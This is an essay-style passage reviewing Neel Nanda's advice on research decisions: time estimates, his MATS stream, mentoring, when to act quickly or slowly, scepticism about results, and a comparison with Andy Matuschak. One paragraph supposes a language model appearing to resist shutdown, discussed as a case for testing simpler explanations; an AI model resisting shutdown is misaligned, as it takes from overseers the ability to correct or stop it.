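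In a weekly review, Nanda compares the hours he spent on each project with his estimates, and tries to work out why any estimate was badly wrong. He has learned from this that unfamiliar tasks always take longer than he expects. For each project he makes a pessimistic estimate, then a second one by imagining that he has to bet $1,000 on finishing in time. The second is often more accurate. He admits that the system is somewhat overengineered.

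Accurate estimates make checkpoints more useful. A researcher who expects an experiment to take ten hours may wrongly conclude at hour 12 that something has gone wrong, and give up. By checking the time log, they could see that similar experiments have always taken 30 hours.

### Time limits in Nanda's MATS stream

To apply to Nanda's stream, his part of MATS, people choose a problem in mechanistic interpretability, work on it for about 12 hours and no more than 20, and send him a write-up of what they learned. General study beforehand doesn't count towards the time limit. The task tests how well applicants choose a problem and judge when to change course, as well as their technical skill.

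For the round with applications due in August 2025, Nanda planned to take about 32 people into a five-week online exploration phase. They would spend the first three weeks preparing part-time, with mini-projects, reading and talks, and the last two on a full-time sprint in pairs. About eight would then continue to a 12-week in-person research phase starting in January 2026. In this phase, each pair writes a paper and meets with Nanda for an hour and a half a week.

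The next round was planned with the same numbers. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced about 32 places in an exploration phase in February and March 2026 and about eight in a research phase from June to August. According to *Neel Nanda*, his MATS profile for that round, Nanda had by then worked with about 60 scholars, up from the 50 he reported in 2025.

Nanda also relies largely on the sprint to decide whom to keep in his stream. Three-quarters of the participants have to leave then, and he warns that some people find the competition very stressful. It may also push participants towards problems that produce something impressive in two weeks, although he says he looks for scepticism and truth-seeking.

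People who leave the stream sometimes continue their research. In an earlier cohort, five people who didn't reach the research phase found other MATS mentors through the exploration phase, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists a stream led by Arthur Conmy, one of Nanda's former scholars, who planned to interview sprint participants Nanda couldn't take.

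### What a mentor adds

Nanda thinks pressing scholars to pivot is one of the most valuable things he does for them. A mentor is well placed to do this because they have put much less effort into the failing idea and have seen more projects fail.

Nanda also uses his own research taste to help scholars. An experienced researcher can quickly spot a flaw in an experiment or say which of three directions looks best, so even a short meeting can help a lot. When Nanda started supervising, he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made. The check-in also gives scholars prone to option paralysis a regular time to hand a decision to their supervisor.

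The evidence from scholars is thin. Nanda reports that they find him motivating and good at generating ideas and finding flaws, but say he expects people to work independently and can be fairly blunt. He also says that Conmy and Josh Engels, who had published several good papers before they joined, told him he added a fair amount of value. Joseph Bloom, a former scholar who now leads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, gives a glowing testimonial in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, but it covers the programme as a whole and doesn't discuss Nanda's supervision.

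Nanda advises researchers to overrule even very senior mentors when their closer knowledge of the problem justifies it. A mentor spends far less time on the problem than the researcher does. Over 12 weeks, a pair of Nanda's scholars gets 18 hours of meetings with him, while each scholar works for about 480 hours. He also thinks many mentors aren't great researchers, or have taste that doesn't suit mechanistic interpretability.

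He therefore suggests using a mentor's judgement as training data. Before a meeting, the researcher writes down their questions and predicts the mentor's answers. They can also rate their own project ideas out of ten before seeing the mentor's ratings. When their predictions or ratings differ substantially from the mentor's, they ask why. The mentor may have noticed something the researcher missed, or the researcher may know a detail that changes the mentor's mind.

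## When a quick choice is a mistake

Nanda warns that researchers who hurry can write careless code, and that fixing the bugs may take more time than they saved by hurrying. Some bugs also go unnoticed. For example, conversations have to be formatted differently for different chat models, and a researcher who uses the wrong format may get answers that are only slightly worse, so the experiment runs and the plot looks normal even though the result is wrong.

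Doing too much at once is also risky. The scholar who attended MATS in early 2026 under other mentors used AI agents to run four substantial experiments at the same time. All four had critical logical flaws because the scholar couldn't follow them closely enough to supervise the agents. Running two at a time worked better. Nanda prefers that researchers gain speed by choosing better experiments and removing inefficiencies rather than by pushing themselves harder.

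He also warns that people who constantly switch projects without exploring any of them properly will learn nothing. As an invented example, if each new project takes a day to set up, a researcher who switches every two days spends half their time on setup, while one who switches every ten days spends a tenth. Beginners who leave at the first difficulty also get no practice at getting unstuck, one of the main skills Nanda wants early projects to teach.

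### Who needs to slow down

Advice to choose quickly helps researchers who never start. Someone who has spent three weeks down a rabbit hole has already chosen, and needs to reassess whether to continue. A researcher who changes projects every two days needs to stick with one for longer.

Nanda tells readers that they probably know which mistake they tend to make. In the 80,000 Hours interview he is less confident, saying that people usually think they need more of whatever they already do too much of. If so, advice to act may appeal most to readers who already act too quickly.

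Researchers can probably diagnose their mistakes better from records than from self-image. Nanda recommends keeping a research log and auditing one's time, though he doesn't suggest using them for this purpose. Two weeks of reading and planning with hardly any experiments would suggest paralysis. Many experiments on one oddity, none of which changed the plan, would suggest a rabbit hole. Several approaches dropped within hours, before any gave a clear result, would suggest too much switching. The same person can make different mistakes at different scales, for example by agonising for a month over which project to choose and then chasing every new idea within it.

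### Choosing what to try and deciding what is true

Nanda is willing to act on a guess, but he is much stricter about what researchers conclude. For example, if a language model appears to resist being shut down, it might be trying to preserve itself, or it might be confused about its instructions. A researcher could test for confusion by rewriting part of the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Trying the wrong idea first might waste an afternoon, but publishing a paper on self-preservation without testing for confusion could waste months and mislead everyone who builds on it.

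Nanda estimates, without giving a count, that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough. He often dismisses a paper because he can see a simple, boring explanation that nobody tested. In 2025 he wrote that he was sure at least one paper he had co-authored in the previous year or two was substantially false.

One of his examples is RMU, a method for making a model unlearn information. Its inventors claimed that it relied on a meaningful direction in the model's internal activity. Later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well, because the method added something large enough to break the model. The inventors would have found this themselves if they had tried a random direction at the start.

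Nanda advises being especially suspicious of exciting results, because few true results are exciting but a fair number of false ones are. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 100 results are true, and that 5 of the true ones and 15 of the false ones are exciting. An exciting result then has only a 25% chance of being true, compared with 50% for results in general.

He also tells researchers not to stop exploring as soon as they have a plausible hypothesis. They should first look for anomalies it doesn't explain and for other hypotheses that fit the results. He thinks they should usually assume that the true explanation is most likely one they haven't thought of yet. The advice to look for anomalies is hard to reconcile with his warning about fixating on one strange result. One way to follow both is to pursue an anomaly only if it could overturn the hypothesis, but researchers can't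 always tell in advance whether it could.

During exploration, though, Nanda thinks it does little harm to believe something false for a while, as long as the researcher keeps trying to disprove it. Too much scepticism at that stage keeps people from following up promising ideas. Once researchers are testing a specific hypothesis, he wants them to spend five minutes listing ways it could be false, and to rely on measurements and randomly chosen examples. A shallow check may still be enough for a minor claim.

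### When more thought pays

More thought is worthwhile if it takes less time than it saves on average. If a bad choice would waste time *L*, and thinking reduces the chance of a bad choice by *d*, then thinking saves *d* × *L* on average.

If thinking reduces the chance of a bad choice from 50% to 25%, it saves an average of 30 minutes on a two-hour test, so ten minutes of thought is reasonable and a day is far too much. On a month-long training run, it saves an average of seven and a half days, so several days of thought would be justified. This assumes that a failed run wastes the whole month. The loss is smaller if the researcher can do other work while the model trains, but a failed run may also use up the project's computing budget.

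The same calculation helps explain why Nanda recommends a pause before any experiment longer than 30 minutes. A five-minute pause before a 30-minute experiment breaks even if it reduces the chance of wasting the experiment by about 17 percentage points. Before a ten-minute experiment, the same pause would need to reduce that chance by 50 points.

A small trial may be more useful than further thought. Nanda suggests first testing code on the smallest possible model and training on a little data, to see whether there is any sign of the expected effect. If a month-long run has a 40% chance of failing, and a two-day trial would catch half of those failures, the trial takes two days and avoids an average of six days of failed running time.

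Late in a project, a long experiment may be the best choice because its result would be conclusive. Nanda says in the 80,000 Hours interview that people often try too hard to run many experiments or very comprehensive ones, when they should first work out which "killer experiment" would establish the claim. Designing that experiment well deserves much more than five minutes.

Researchers should also take longer over choices that are hard to reverse. In the same interview, Nanda recommends saying yes to opportunities, even frightening ones, "so long as the downside is pretty low". His example is taking over his team at Google DeepMind after the previous lead unexpectedly stepped down. He reasoned that if he did badly, he would step down and the company would have to find someone else. But a poor leader can waste months of other people's work, so the downside was probably larger than that.

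People can sometimes reduce the downside by keeping a way out. When Nanda was considering AI safety, he had a job offer from Jane Street, a trading firm. He took a gap year to do three AI safety internships, knowing he could leave the field if he hated it. He also says a PhD needn't be a four-to-six-year commitment, because students can often take a year's leave or drop out when something better comes along.

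Other choices affect too many people to be made quickly. If a safety researcher changes the code that a company uses to run its model for customers, every other team that uses the code has to check whether the change affects them. The researcher should consult those teams first, even if that takes weeks.

### Is there an upside to doing nothing?

Waiting does little harm when a researcher has other work to do, and it can bring useful information. Nanda's claim that "There's no upside to doing nothing" is therefore false as a general rule. It comes from his post on option paralysis, where he was writing about things like exercise and blogging. If another group is about to release a dataset that would answer the question, building a rival one this week makes little sense. The MATS scholar from early 2026 avoided two dead ends after learning, while chatting at dinner, that other people were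 already pursuing the same ideas.

The claim is more accurate for people who are paralysed, because they are rarely waiting for anything in particular. Nanda learned nothing about the best form of exercise during the month he spent not exercising. People unsure whether they have a good reason to wait could ask what they expect to learn and by when.

Some opportunities are also worth declining. In his post on the illusion of doing nothing, Nanda accepts that someone who took every risky opportunity would probably lose out on average, and that judging opportunities takes skill and practice. He objects that people turn opportunities down out of habit, without ever deciding how they want to respond to them. He recommends that people regularly review the decisions they are putting off, and argues that spending 5% of their time to make the rest 10% more effective is an excellent trade. It would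 increase what they achieve by 4.5% (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045).

Nanda also suggests taking every borderline opportunity, to counteract a tendency to refuse too many. Someone who already has six unfinished projects should probably decline them instead.

### The case for slow work

Quick action can be a way of avoiding a hard problem. Matuschak (2022), in *Cultivating depth and stillness in research*, describes struggling with this after moving from the tech industry to design research. He was used to steady progress, and when he wasn't making any, he would start building something too early, read more background material or obsess over minor details. Each lapse seemed insignificant, but he could go weeks without concentrating on the main problem long enough to make progress.

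Matuschak attributes this partly to fear. A lack of progress made him doubt his ability, and producing something visible was a way to escape the doubt. He says his most gratifying past work never came from an impulse to produce output.

A serious objection to choosing an option after five minutes and running with it is that this can be a respectable way to stop thinking about the problem. A researcher who quickly builds a prototype may have overcome paralysis or may be avoiding further thought, and the two can look the same to other people.

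Nanda doesn't respond to Matuschak, but some of his advice partly answers the objection. He tells researchers to make regular time to think and reflect, without feeling pressure to produce results constantly. He also says it's fine to stop for half a day to learn background. But most of the reflection he describes is about whether to continue with a plan, whereas Matuschak wants long periods of concentration on the problem itself.

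They also differ on curiosity. Matuschak finds that it leads him to interesting ideas, and he thinks it best to set a project aside if he can't find a version of the problem that makes him curious. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also values curiosity, but warns that intellectually satisfying research isn't necessarily important.

Matuschak and Nanda disagree partly because they are describing different kinds of work. Matuschak says that his methods aren't meant to generalise, and that aimless exploration and straightforward execution need other practices. His approach seems best suited to conceptual problems that no quick experiment would help with, while Nanda's is better suited to problems where a researcher can test an idea within minutes.

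### Working hours

Matuschak gets more done in a six- to seven-hour block each morning, with short breaks, than he used to in nine or ten hours spread over the day. He found this schedule by setting his watch to prompt him at random times to rate his mental energy. A year of ratings showed that he had been taking a long lunch break while his energy was still high, then returning to work just as it collapsed at about 2pm.

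He also spent 40 days testing work periods of 25, 35, 45 and 55 minutes, choosing one at random each morning. The two longer periods gave him almost an hour more working time per day, but his focus was shallow about twice as often with 55-minute periods as with 25-minute ones. The longer periods did no noticeable harm in the first two hours of the day. This is one person rating his own focus, so it is weak evidence of what would suit anyone else, but other researchers could easily copy the method.

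Nanda agrees that working fast doesn't require working long hours. He says the best researchers he has worked with get more than twice as much done as the merely good ones, and credits this partly to research taste and good prioritisation. *Explore Understand Distill*, the first post in his series on research, recommends taking breaks because they typically increase productive time overall.

Some MATS participants work much longer hours. The early-2026 scholar estimated that most people worked 10 to 12 hours a day on weekdays, sometimes 14, and probably two to eight hours on Saturday and Sunday. The scholar found this surprisingly sustainable because MATS took care of meals and many other chores. But most of the participants who later discussed the estimate with the scholar disagreed, saying the scholar had worked longer than average. The long hours didn't prevent bad choices. At weekly meetings,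 the scholar sometimes discovered that a full day's work had been doomed from the start.

### Fields with slow feedback

A quick choice is safest when the researcher soon finds out whether it was wrong. Nanda considers short feedback loops a big advantage of mechanistic interpretability over other areas of machine learning. Even in this field, it can take months to learn whether a project was a good idea, so his case for choosing quickly is stronger for experiments than for whole projects.

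Money can sometimes speed up the feedback. The early-2026 scholar realised that 32 processors could do in 30 minutes what two would do in eight hours. Both options use 16 processor-hours, but the faster one leaves time to try something else the same day.

Researchers can't shorten a five-year study of patients this way. They could still choose quickly among interviews, pilot studies and analyses of existing data, but they should spend much longer designing the main study, because they may get only one attempt.

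### The limits of Nanda's evidence

Nanda's advice rests mainly on his experience as a researcher and supervisor. He reports in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* that all recent scholars in his research phase had published a paper at a top machine learning conference. In one cohort, five of the eight scholars had started with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability.

But these scholars are highly selected. They had to do well in a research task and then a competitive sprint. Nanda says in the 80,000 Hours interview that he tries to choose people who can already prioritise and work fairly independently. Such people might have succeeded with different advice. They also had funding, a research partner and weekly supervision. Nanda thinks better AI tools account for a good part of the improvement he saw in his scholars over six months.

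Nanda also reports that the median participant rates the exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. But these participants chose to take part and were rating the whole phase, so their ratings don't measure how much his advice on making decisions helped them.

It would be fairer to compare scholars who narrowly reached the research phase with those who narrowly missed it, because the two groups should have similar ability. But this comparison would measure the effect of the whole research phase, and both groups would already have had access to Nanda's advice. Testing the advice itself would require giving it to some researchers and not to others who were otherwise treated the same.

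Nanda acknowledges some of these limits. He told 80,000 Hours that he has a decent sample size for advice on how to do research, but that he probably filters for a certain kind of person and that interpretability is a certain kind of field. He also attributes most of his success to luck.
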